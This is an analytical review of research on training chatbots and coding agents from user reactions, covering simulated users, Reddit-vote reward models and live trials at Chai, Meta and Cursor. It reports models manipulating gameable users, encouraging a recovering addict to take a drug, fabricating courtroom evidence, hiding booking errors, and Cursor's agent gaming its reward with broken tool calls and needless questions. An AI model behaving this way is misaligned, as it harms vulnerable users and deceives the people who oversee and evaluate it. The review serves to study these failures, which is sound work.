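A developer using standard safety tests would not have found the problem with the chatbots in the 2024 experiment. Williams and colleagues gave them two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one. The other checks whether it praises an argument, poem or mathematical solution more after the user says they like it. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original.

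The tests contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. A chatbot that encourages gambling only in people who seem dependent on it would not be expected to do so in a quiz. Adding safety examples to the training improved the test scores but left most of the harm in therapy conversations, so a company that relied on those scores could have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

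Eshuijs and colleagues tested whether seven safety benchmarks, run before training, could predict which models would become harmful. Most predicted this poorly. Scores on a sycophancy benchmark predicted exploitation well in the advice setting but not in therapy conversations. Samples of the models' replies before training didn't reveal the danger either.

A more promising check is to have a judge examine conversations like those the model trained on. This caught the open encouragement in therapy talk and politics but was less effective at catching subtle steering. It also depends on the developer's cooperation, since outsiders rarely have access to the training conversations.

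### What the models wrote about their reasons

Williams and colleagues asked a trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before it replied. It had not done this during training, but training had still changed its reasoning. The chatbot almost always presented harmful advice as being for the user's own good. With one user recovering from addiction, it planned to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy", and then told him to take the drug.

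In a deliberately extreme case, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user. The chatbot advised against the drug in only one of 20 replies. In another, it reversed the facts and reasoned that the user would die *without* the drug. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who construct arguments for what they already want to do.

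Such passages may not show a plan to manipulate, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produced the reply, and the prompt had pushed this model to keep looking for deeper motives until it reached a "root". The safer conclusion is that writing out its reasoning did not restrain the model.

The courtroom experiment gives another reason for caution about inferring intent. Wei and colleagues showed the prosecutor models claims the models had invented and asked whether they were true. As training went on, the models became more likely to accept these claims as real evidence, especially in the middle of a trial. Some of the fabrication may therefore be error rather than deliberate deception, though this makes little difference to the juror.

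### How closely simulated users resemble people

Simulations can't measure the share of real users who reward harmful replies, which is the most important number in this debate, because researchers set the share among simulated users when they write the prompts. Williams and colleagues reply that their results matter as long as a small minority of such users exists. This is plausible, but targeting a very small group is worthwhile only if its members are easy to recognise.

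Simulated users also behave differently from people in ordinary tasks. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 451 people to carry out 165 customer-service tasks that researchers usually give to simulated customers. On a 0-to-100 scale of resemblance to human users, groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0. GPT-4o-mini, which played the whole audience in *Moloch's Bargain* and the users in the 2024 advice setting, scored 72.1. The four models trained specifically to imitate people scored 67.2 or lower.

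The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to provide all their information at once, and when the agent made a mistake they tried something else instead of objecting. They also rated the service more favourably than people did. An agent that trains on such customers may face no penalty for behaviour that real ones would punish. El and Zou similarly note that real readers, unlike their simulated audience, can use outside knowledge to catch a false claim.

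But simulations also leave out things that could make people easier to manipulate, such as loneliness or months of attachment to a chatbot. Williams and colleagues tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but the training was too unstable to show whether longer contact made manipulation worse. So it is unclear whether results from simulated users overstate or understate the danger.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that the simulations were least reliable as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A developer who used simulated users to check for targeted harm could therefore miss it in the groups that the simulator represents badly.

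Simulated users are sometimes part of a product's real training. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly use them for reinforcement learning. An agent trained that way can learn whatever tricks work on the simulator. El and Zou add that shoppers may send AI agents to buy for them, in which case a model playing a customer would be a fairly accurate stand-in.

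Estimating how common gameable users are requires evidence from real people. Williams and colleagues did not repeat their loop on real users because of the cost and possible ethical problems. A safer compromise is to train in simulation and then show the results to people who have agreed to judge them, as El and Zou did with sales pitches. Researchers could extend that test to false booking confirmations or flattering advice, measure how many people approve, and give them a full explanation afterwards. This would provide an estimate without first training a chatbot to exploit real users.

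## Training experiments on archived Reddit votes

Archived votes have a clear advantage over simulated users because real people cast them. Researchers can also train an agent on them without exposing anyone to the agent. But Reddit members mostly vote on comments addressed to somebody else, so an agent trained on their votes learns to please onlookers more than the person it is talking to.

In KARMA, the most detailed recent experiment, Scott and Roberts trained six models on predicted votes. Most became less toxic and slightly better at recognising jokes. Scott and Roberts also conclude that the training made models less factual, but their tables only partly support this.

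### Earlier datasets of votes

In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) assembled 133 million pairs of Reddit comments from 2011 and 2012. To limit the effects of timing and community size, they compared only replies to the same comment that were written within an hour of each other. In response to "I love NLP!", their model ranked "Me too!" below replies that gave a reason or asked a question. The rank correlation between a comment's net votes and its number of direct replies was only 0.35, which suggests that votes and replies measure rather different things.

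*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), from Anthropic, used 1.1 million Reddit pairs to train a reward model before training it on annotators' judgements. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset has 385,000 pairs from 18 communities, about a ninth of them from r/changemyview. In each pair, the preferred comment was posted later but scored higher, so its higher score can't be explained by having had more time to collect votes.

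That dataset is still in use. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains models on some of its pairs and grades them with a scoring model also trained on the dataset, so Reddit users' preferences affect both the training and the grades.

### How KARMA works

The delta-tuned model in the Zurich experiment only imitated comments that had won. KARMA also learns from comments that did badly. It has five steps:

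1. Scott and Roberts took discussions from Pushshift, a public archive of Reddit. After removing explicit, non-English and non-text material, they had about 400,000 comments on 80,000 posts in 14,000 communities.
2. They labelled a comment as rewarded if its score reached at least 40% of its parent's score.
3. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters to predict this label from the comment, the original post, the parent comment and some neighbouring replies. It did not see the community's name, the author or the time.
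4. They used the predicted probability as the reward in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with a penalty for drifting from the original model.
5. They trained each of the six models twice, once on ordinary chat prompts and once on Reddit conversations. The same reward model scored the replies both times.

The reward model had an AUC of 0.75, meaning it would score a randomly chosen rewarded comment higher than a randomly chosen unrewarded one three times out of four. Guessing would give 0.5.

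The 40% rule adjusts for the size of a community, since a reply needs 40 points under a parent with 100 but only 4 under a parent with 10. It works badly at low scores. A Reddit comment starts with one point, so under a parent with two points a reply counts as rewarded even if nobody votes on it. Under a parent at −10, a reply at −4 would also count as rewarded. Scott and Roberts don't mention excluding such cases. Unlike Gao and colleagues and the Stanford researchers, they didn't correct for timing, so some comments probably counted as rewarded partly because they came early.

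### What changed in the models

The table shows how many of the six models improved on each test, taking Scott and Roberts's own view of which direction is better.

| Test | Improved after training on chat | Improved after training on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising humour | 6 | 6 |
| Classifying sentiment | 5 | 1 |
| Stereotyped bias | 6 | 5 |
| Toxicity | 5 | 3 |
| Sycophancy | 5 | 2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0 | 0 |
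| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0 | 3 |

The humour gains are consistent but tiny. The average score rose by about 0.01 with chat data and 0.015 with Reddit data, and the best trained model reached 0.535. These scores appear to be accuracies. If they are, the models were still close to guessing, because the benchmark contains equal numbers of jokes and ordinary sentences. This is weak evidence that votes teach a model to "read the room".

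With chat data, toxicity fell more clearly, from an average of 0.073 to 0.050, though it barely changed in LLaMA-8B. With Reddit data, toxicity rose in both Falcon models and in LLaMA-8B but fell in all three Pythia models. The reward model was the same, so the difference must come from the conversations the models trained on.

A reward learned from Reddit can reduce toxicity because Reddit votes don't favour toxicity on average. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) analysed 11 million posts in 100 communities and estimated that toxicity lowers the odds of a high score by about 5%. They studied posts, while KARMA learned from comments.

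The bias result is harder to interpret. The test compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence and its anti-stereotyped counterpart, and Scott and Roberts treat lower scores as better. But a model with no preference would presumably score zero. Five of the six models already scored below zero, and chat training pushed them further from it. The smallest, Pythia-70M, went from −0.19 to −2.07, which may be a new distortion rather than an improvement. Racial bias did not improve even with chat data, and Scott and Roberts suspect that the reward model was responsible.

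| Model | Sycophancy: before / chat / Reddit | TruthfulQA: before / chat / Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | 0.482 / 0.383 / 0.182 | −23.3 / −34.6 / −31.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.470 / 0.355 / 0.210 | −21.6 / −35.1 / −38.4 |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.998 / 1.011 / 1.103 | −23.0 / −36.2 / −31.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.001 / −0.011 / 0.003 | −17.5 / −19.4 / −5.4 |
| Pythia-1B | −0.002 / −0.012 / 0.003 | −23.2 / −37.4 / −5.4 |
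| Pythia-6.9B | −0.003 / −0.010 / 0.002 | −26.8 / −34.9 / −21.0 |

Chat training lowered sycophancy in five models, but only the two Falcon models changed much. The other three were Pythia models that started near zero and fell by about 0.01. LLaMA-8B, the most sycophantic model at the start, rose from 0.998 to 1.011. Scott and Roberts call this a large increase, although its increase with Reddit data was eight times as big. They suggest that the reward was easier for LLaMA-8B to hack because the reward model was also a LLaMA.

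They report that the overall change in sycophancy was not significant. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test (which considers the direction and relative size of each change) on the six pairs of scores gives a p-value of about 0.22, which is consistent with that result. But their conclusion lists sycophancy among the things that chat training reliably reduced.

### Did karma make the models less truthful?

According to the abstract, factuality fell "across all conditions". This is true of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where all 12 scores fell. The drops were small, averaging about half a percentage point with chat data and just over one point with Reddit data. The Pythia models scored no better than guessing on this test even before this training, so their results are weak evidence of lost knowledge.

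TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Scores on it fell in all six models trained on chat but rose in the three Pythia models trained on Reddit.

Those rises may not be real improvements either. Pythia-1B has about 14 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M, yet after training on Reddit the two had the same bias and sycophancy scores to three decimal places. Their TruthfulQA scores were −5.435 and −5.436. Both models may have collapsed into similar, uninformative output, or the tables may contain a mistake.

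The TruthfulQA scores are also hard to interpret. Scott and Roberts explain only that higher is better, but negative numbers of this size look like log-probabilities of the correct answers. If so, a fall means that the model assigned lower probability to true answers. It might have assigned lower probability to the false answers too, in which case it would be no more likely to repeat a misconception than before.

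Scott and Roberts argue that the reward caused the drop in truthfulness. The chat-trained models never trained on Reddit conversations and kept almost all their general knowledge, so neither noisy data nor general forgetting seems to explain the drop. This is plausible, but the experiment has no control for the training procedure. They could have repeated it with a reward model trained on shuffled labels, or on votes from a different forum. If TruthfulQA scores had fallen just as far, karma would not be the cause.

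*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared three forums by training the same model on 800,000 pairs from each, then testing how often it preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one. The model did so 59.4% of the time after training on Reddit votes and 62.1% after training on votes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Guessing would give 50%, so Reddit's votes seem to favour correct answers slightly. Stack Exchange did better on every benchmark, and the researchers, most of them at Alibaba, used 15 million of its pairs to train a reward model that they added to the company's internal training pipeline. Their reward models also got better at detecting deliberately flawed answers as the voting data grew.

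The two findings are compatible, because TruthfulQA consists of questions on which popular belief is often wrong, and a popular vote should do worst on those. Style may also matter. Goyal and colleagues found that tentative language reduces a post's chance of a high score, so a reward learned from karma might discourage a model from admitting doubt, though KARMA did not test for this.

### Why the better predictor trained a worse agent

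Scott and Roberts trained a second reward model that also took each comment's subreddit, date and time as input. It predicted karma better than the first, with an AUC of 0.77. They then used it to retrain two of the models.

| Test | Falcon-1B: before / text only / with metadata | Pythia-1B: before / text only / with metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Humour (higher is better) | 0.498 / 0.514 / 0.491 | 0.500 / 0.501 / 0.499 |
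| Bias (lower is better) | −0.133 / −0.239 / −0.226 | −0.200 / −0.431 / −0.300 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.058 / 0.041 / 0.100 | 0.071 / 0.053 / −0.018 |
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.482 / 0.383 / 0.593 | −0.002 / −0.012 / −0.015 |

Their explanation is shortcut learning, in which a model gets good results from convenient clues without learning what its developers wanted. If early comments in a joke forum nearly always do well, a reward model given the forum and the posting time can predict a comment's success using little information from the joke itself.

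To see why this hurts the agent, suppose that the reward is a simple sum,

$$r(x,y,m) = g(m) + h(x,y),$$

where $m$ is the subreddit and time, $x$ is the conversation and $y$ is the reply. The agent chooses only $y$. Whatever $g(m)$ is, it is the same for every reply the agent could give, so it can't teach the agent which one to prefer. All the useful guidance comes from $h$. The AUC measures how well the whole sum predicts karma, so it can rise because of a better $g$ even while $h$ gets worse.

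There may also be a simpler cause. An ordinary chat has no subreddit or Reddit posting time. If Scott and Roberts used chat prompts here, as they did for the text-only results in the table, the reward model's metadata inputs were missing or made up. They don't explain how they handled this.

The evidence is limited. Falcon-1B did worse than its text-only version on all four tests, but Pythia-1B did better on toxicity and sycophancy. Pythia-1B's toxicity score is also the only one in the paper below zero, which is strange for a measure of toxicity. The result is a good reason not to choose a reward model on predictive accuracy alone, but two small models are too few to show how often the problem occurs.

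### Consent to the reuse of old posts and votes

KARMA depends on people who wrote comments and people who voted on them, and the two groups have different grounds for complaint. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020), which describes the archive, lists the author's account name and the net score among the details stored for each comment, but not who voted. Researchers therefore can't ask voters for permission or remove their votes on request, but no one can learn anything about a particular voter from the data either. A voter's main objection would be that they voted to move a comment up a page, possibly years ago, and not to train a machine.

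Commenters have a stronger objection, since the archive contains their words. The version Baumgartner and colleagues describe has 5.6 billion comments from 2005 to 2019, and their paper has no section on users' consent. KARMA may use later comments too, because its published example training item mentions "the AI era".

Reddit's user agreement now gives the company "the right to use Your Content to train AI and machine learning models", a clause that Dr_Jeff (2026), a contributor to a website that annotates terms of service, quotes in *Your personal data is used for automated decision-making, profiling or AI training*. Reddit seems to have added the clause in 2024. In a filing with California, the *AB 587 Terms of Service Report* (2024), the company mentions adding an example from its Public Content Policy to the licence. Somebody who posted in 2012 could not have read the clause, and it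 is doubtful that a vote counts as "content".

More importantly, users grant that licence to Reddit, and it doesn't follow that they have agreed to let anyone who downloads a third-party archive do the same. Stanford's researchers acknowledge that they had no agreement with Reddit and that users own what they post. According to Axios' *Reddit CEO* (2024), businesses that license Reddit's data must agree not to archive content that users have deleted. Reddit can't easily impose that condition on copies already in circulation.

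Researchers who only read old posts usually don't seek consent either. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of teenagers' use of AI companions, explains that asking for consent would have meant contacting many minors about sensitive disclosures. Its researchers paraphrase every excerpt and withhold the text of the posts. An ethics review for *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) classified the Reddit data as public and low-risk.

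These are reasonable precautions for a study that reports general patterns. They protect people less well when the posts become training data, because a model may memorise them, as Oh, Vrakas and colleagues (2025) warn in *PETLP*. Stanford's dataset includes more than 7,000 pairs from a forum for medical questions and 23,000 from one for legal advice, where a memorised post could do real harm. Public posts also remain personal data under European law.

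Many people would probably object to training on their votes without consent if asked. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or develop AI. Of the public respondents, 90% opposed training on copyrighted material without explicit consent, compared with 64% of the practitioners. The sample was not representative, and the question was not about votes.

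Asking communities for consent may be practical even though asking every author is not. A team building a dataset like Stanford's could write to the moderators of 18 forums. Some would probably agree, since the moderators of r/changemyview have said they are happy to share data with researchers. This would be much harder with 14,000 communities, as in KARMA, though a developer could choose to use fewer.

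### From archived votes to live ones

Scott and Roberts measured success with benchmarks, and nobody posted the KARMA models' replies on Reddit, so it is unknown whether those replies would earn more karma than the originals. A live audience could correct or downvote a false claim, whereas the reward model always gives the same reply the same score.

The sycophancy results are especially hard to apply to chatbots. When a user taps a heart, the agent is rewarded by the same person it has flattered. On Reddit, a reply that contradicts the poster can do well because onlookers enjoy it. An agent also can't learn from everyone's combined votes which individuals are easy to flatter, which was the main danger in the simulations with gameable users. The fall in the Falcon models' sycophancy is therefore little reassurance about training on live reactions from individual users.

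With live voting, an agent could also raise its score a great deal without writing better comments. In KARMA, the agent could not choose when or where to post, but an agent posting on Reddit could learn to reply within minutes, pick the busiest communities and avoid threads where good answers rarely get noticed. Early upvotes might then attract more, because Stanford's researchers note that people can see a comment's score and are more likely to upvote one whose score is already high.

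## Live trials on the users of chatbots and coding agents

Chai Research, Meta and Cursor have all used their users' live reactions to train or select agents. The rewarded reaction usually became more common, but the side effects depended on the reward signal. Meta's chatbot, which was rewarded for heart reactions, started saying goodbye too early. Cursor's coding agent, which lost reward for bad edits, learned to avoid editing.

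### Longer conversations and return visits

On the Chai app, people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. For trials published in 2023, Irvine and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, as the chatbot. They had fine-tuned it on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. A smaller reward model, trained on up to 24 million chatbot responses, predicted how users would react. For each message, the app generated four candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score, a method called best-of-N selection.

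The team randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without the reward model. Most tests lasted about twelve hours and measured conversation length. The team tested the more promising reward models for 30 days on new users, with at least 10,000 in each group.

The paper's headline results are conversations up to 70% longer and retention more than 30% higher. The largest increase in conversation length in its tables is 51%. Choosing from 16 replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%. Combined, the two gains would come to about 71%, which may explain the 70% figure, but we can't be sure because the paper still has "X%" in places where a number should be. The retention figure comes from a 30-day test of three reward models, each compared with using no reward model.

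| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. Irvine and colleagues don't give the absolute rates, so a 30% gain could mean that 13 users in 100 came back instead of 10.

The reward model that predicted whether users would regenerate a response barely lengthened conversations, but it raised retention about twice as much as the one that predicted whether they would keep talking. A company that judged the three reward models by conversation length would have picked the worst one for retention. This fits the model of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in which return visits are better evidence of benefit to users than long sessions.

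Star ratings gave a similar result. A reward model trained to avoid one-star and two-star responses lengthened conversations by 9.8%, but one trained to pick out four-star responses lengthened them by only 1.2%, which could be chance. Learning which responses people disliked seems to have been more useful than learning which ones they liked.

The measure of conversation length leaves out the longest conversations. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% (over 6,000) had more than 500, and 0.1% had more than 5,000. A few enormous conversations would dominate any average, so the team averaged only those with up to 100 messages. This is statistically sensible, but it excludes the conversations in which dependence would be most likely to show. If a reward model had turned 90-message conversations into 500-message ones, the average would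 have gone down. Irvine and colleagues also report no measure of truthfulness, safety or well-being, so the side effects on Chai's users are unknown.

### Hearts and early goodbyes

Han and colleagues changed the weights of the model behind Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot. They first trained a reward model on a million conversations, oversampling heart reactions to make up 10% of the examples instead of 0.1%. The reward model was good at predicting hearts (an AUC of 0.85) but poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to refusals, even when refusing was right, because people seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request.

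Training combined rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3) with predicted hearts, which had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the three resulting versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million responses | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
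| 0.1 | about 1,097 (+9.7%) | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 (+28%) | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness and safety figures come from fixed sets of test prompts, not from the trial's conversations. In their introduction, Han and colleagues write that hearts rose "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but both got worse in each of the heart-trained versions. They put the loss of helpfulness at 4% and 16%, but those percentages mean little because the score has no natural zero. The loss is noticeable but not severe if the score is on the usual scale for reward models trained on pairs of responses, where a gap of 0.25 gives the original version's answer about a 56% chance of being preferred, instead of 50%.

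The 28% gain in hearts is well supported, with a 95% interval from 19% to 37%. The 9.7% gain could be chance. Its interval runs from 0.7% to 19%, and even that is too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may have sent many.

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart. The version with the highest weight learned to say things like "Bye! Sending Love!" and sometimes said goodbye on every turn, most often when the user's message was unclear. One heart-trained version answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. When a user said their day was going badly, the original ended its reply by asking what was on their mind, while a heart-trained version ended with a list of resources.

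The goodbyes probably explain little of the gain, though. Per million responses, the version with the highest weight said goodbye about 21,000 more times than the original and received 280 more hearts. If responses with a goodbye receive hearts at twice the normal rate, the extra goodbyes account for about 21 of those 280. Most of the rest presumably came from the more cheerful tone, which included more exclamation marks. A developer who removed the goodbyes would therefore have fixed the obvious fault but kept most of the training's other effects. Han and colleagues did not test whether the warmer versions agreed with users more often when the users were wrong.

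Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. That breakdown is by type of conversation, not type of user, so it can't show whether the model targeted gameable users.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. Users whose share of hearted responses on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. But people who like the chatbot may both heart more responses and return more often. Even if hearts did cause people to return, the trial's 0.028-percentage-point increase in the heart rate would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%. Han and colleagues don't report retention for the trial itself, and they suspect that the goodbyes could harm long-term engagement.

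### Eight public versions of Meta's AI characters

In Meta's other, much longer chatbot trial, Nie and colleagues released eight successive versions of the model behind the company's AI characters between August 2024 and March 2025. They tested each for a week, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the current one. Annotators' preferences were the main reward in training, and users' reactions helped select the training examples, but the company judged the results by engagement.

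It used two measures. *Breadth* is the average share of days, or similar units, in the test period on which users were active. *Depth* is the total activity per user, counting only users who were active at all. That exclusion is a weakness, because a version that drove away casual users would score higher on depth.

The largest gains by any version were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but their results table shows only six that did. One version had a slightly negative estimate for breadth, and another lost 2.9% in depth.

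The version that lost depth, the twelfth overall, is a clear example of over-optimisation. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time, and real users were less engaged. The team concluded that a new version should win no more than 65% of these comparisons and wrote that later versions kept to the limit. But the fourteenth version won 68.1% on user traffic and had the largest gain in breadth, and the eleventh won 66.5% and also did very well. The disagreement between the two reward models seems to have been a better warning than a high win rate.

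Some habits spread without any reward. In one experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model, so using them could not raise the agent's reward. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model imitates the style of earlier turns in a conversation. When those turns come from a previous version of the same chatbot, each version can pass its habits to the next.

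The team also let the characters send pictures unprompted, which, along with other changes, raised breadth by 2.1%. It tracked refusals, preachiness, formatting and sentiment, among other things. None of its published measures covers users' well-being, although the conversations are supposed to centre partly on it.

### Advertising text trained on clicks

Meta has also used people's clicks to train a model that rewrites advertisements. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) took ads that advertisers had run with several different texts but the same picture and audience. They paired the texts and marked the one with more clicks per view as preferred. They trained a reward model on these pairs, then used reinforcement learning to train the ad-writing model to score well on it, with a penalty for long texts.

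The team trained the model once, on archived clicks from earlier, human-written ads, and then tested it live. For ten weeks in 2024, 34,849 American advertisers received suggestions from either the click-trained model or one that only imitated well-written ads. The share of views that led to a click was about 3.3% with the click-trained model and 3.1% with the other, a relative gain of 6.7% (95% interval roughly 0.7% to 13%). Advertisers with the click-trained model also created 18.5% more variations of their ads, so they apparently liked its suggestions.

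Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks stand in for purchases, which are what advertisers really want but were too rare to train on. The main results don't cover whether the new texts were more misleading or whether people who clicked were glad they had. El and Zou's simulated sales pitches became slightly more misleading under similar training, so it would have been worth checking whether these ads did too. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the performance of the model's own ads back into training, which would turn their method into a live loop.

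### Code that stays in the project

Cursor runs two live loops. One trains Tab, a feature that suggests code as a programmer types and that handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

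$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by staying silent unless the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor releases a new version and collects reactions to it within two hours, then trains again.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) while seeing fewer that they didn't want. This is probably the clearest benefit in any of the published trials.

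The other loop trains Composer, the agent that carries out whole coding tasks. Jackson and colleagues collect billions of tokens of interaction with the current version, convert users' responses into rewards and adjust all the model's weights. They run automated tests to catch regressions before releasing the update. The short cycle matters because the method works best on reactions to the version being trained. With data from older versions, training would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

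In A/B tests, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, and don't make clear whether these are relative changes. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which could account for some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups. Chai's team found that adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%, even though what the chatbot wrote didn't change.

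Composer found two ways of avoiding penalties:

- **Broken tool calls.** The agent works by calling tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw out training examples in which the call was invalid. Failing at a hard task therefore made an honest attempt less likely in future, but never made a broken call less likely. Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.
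- **Needless questions.** Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose anything for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Left alone, the rate of editing would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the decline and changed the reward.

The incentive to ask questions resembles the one Cursor deliberately built into Tab, because in both cases holding back is safer than making a bad attempt. Silence is useful to a programmer who is typing, but a needless question doesn't help someone who has handed over a task and is waiting for the result.

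### Approval and outcome

A heart, a thumbs-up or a click records that something appealed to a person. A coding agent can also be judged by whether people keep its edits in their projects, which is harder to influence with a friendly tone because people don't keep broken code.

The choice of reward signal affects how often a model asks clarifying questions. Meta AI asked fewer follow-up questions when hearts were rewarded, and thumbs-ups also favoured answers over questions in the AI characters. Composer asked too many questions because asking helped it avoid bad marks. None of these signals measured whether a question was needed.

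Approval can also mislead because of when people give it. Nie and colleagues found that users often tap a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when pleasantries are common, and they compare the effect to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Positive reactions also varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by identifying the type of conversation, regardless of the quality of the reply.

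But outcome signals can also mislead. An edit can stay because it works, because the programmer never read it, or because the project was abandoned. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a trial in the AI search of RedNote, a Chinese social platform, with 10% of live traffic in each group. It interprets changes in users' behaviour as a sign that they had less need to rephrase their searches. That could mean they found what they wanted, but a wrong answer that looked complete would have the same effect.

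A simple improvement would be to give approval less influence when other measures disagree. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only for responses that score well on helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores. A farewell would then earn credit if the user was leaving, but not if they had just said hello. This would help with the misplaced goodbyes, but only to the extent that the helpfulness score is accurate.

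### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more opportunities to cheat, because it can exploit any weakness in the way a company collects and scores reactions. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. Real users are trying to get work done and will complain, which makes every attempted hack "a bug report", whereas an agent that games the score in a simulation just gets a higher score.

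In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, real customers objected to mistakes more readily than simulated ones did. If a coding agent falsely claims to have fixed a crash, the user will probably find out the next time the program runs.

As Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, the argument holds only if the reward truly captures what users want. In both of their examples, it didn't. Cursor discovered the needless questions through its own monitoring, not a wave of complaints. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the broken tool calls. So the examples show only that a company can catch cheating if it watches its agent closely, not that users will expose it.

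Users can only penalise faults they notice. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour of a suggested edit, which is long enough to find code that doesn't run but often too short to find a hidden security hole. Williams and colleagues' booking agent similarly took advantage of what the traveller couldn't see by hiding its errors. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before anyone checks on them, and think the feedback will be rarer but clearer because users will judge a finished result. That seems right for results that are easy to test, but a busy user may be more inclined to trust a large piece of work that takes a day to review.

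The argument is much weaker for companion chatbots. A person who enjoys being flattered has no failing program to alert them that something is wrong, and the heart they send accurately reflects how they feel. If the agent flatters only the users who reward flattery, other users will have no reason to complain either.

Cursor may also get the least feedback from the users best able to catch bad code. According to Cursor's *Privacy and data* page, Privacy Mode, which keeps a customer's data out of training, is on by default for teams. The reactions used to train Composer therefore probably come disproportionately from individuals, who are less likely to have a colleague reviewing each change.

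### What users were told

The published papers on the chatbot trials contain very little about whether users were told about the trials or could choose whether to take part. A company may have told users more in its app or terms of service, but the papers don't describe this.

| Trial | Notice or review described | Choice described |
|---|---|---|
| Chai's chatbots | None | None |
| Hearts on Meta AI | An internal board approved the study as "minimal risk"; Meta analysed de-identified conversations under its Terms of Service | None |
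| Meta's AI characters | Safety and privacy checks, but no notice to users | None |
| Facebook advertising text | Advertisers saw the suggested texts before using them | Advertisers could edit or ignore the suggestions |
| Cursor's Composer | Public pages on how Cursor uses customers' data | Privacy Mode |

Meta's internal review covered a study whose strongest version the researchers knew was less helpful on their own tests. "Minimal risk" may still be a fair description for most people who got an odd goodbye, but it is less obviously fair for people looking for relationship support or companionship, where the training had some of its largest effects. The advertising trial gave advertisers a choice but offered no equivalent to the people whose clicks were used to measure its success.

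Irvine and colleagues also released Chai's data, a collection of 50 million partial conversations with notes on whether the user kept talking, asked for another response or gave a star rating. The number of separate conversations is much smaller, because each appears once for every response. The researchers describe the conversations as anonymised but don't explain how. Removing names and account numbers is not enough if a person has told their chatbot where they work and why their marriage is failing, because those details can identify them in a way that a vote in a Reddit archive can't. A user who later regretted sending such a message could delete their account but not other people's copies of the data.

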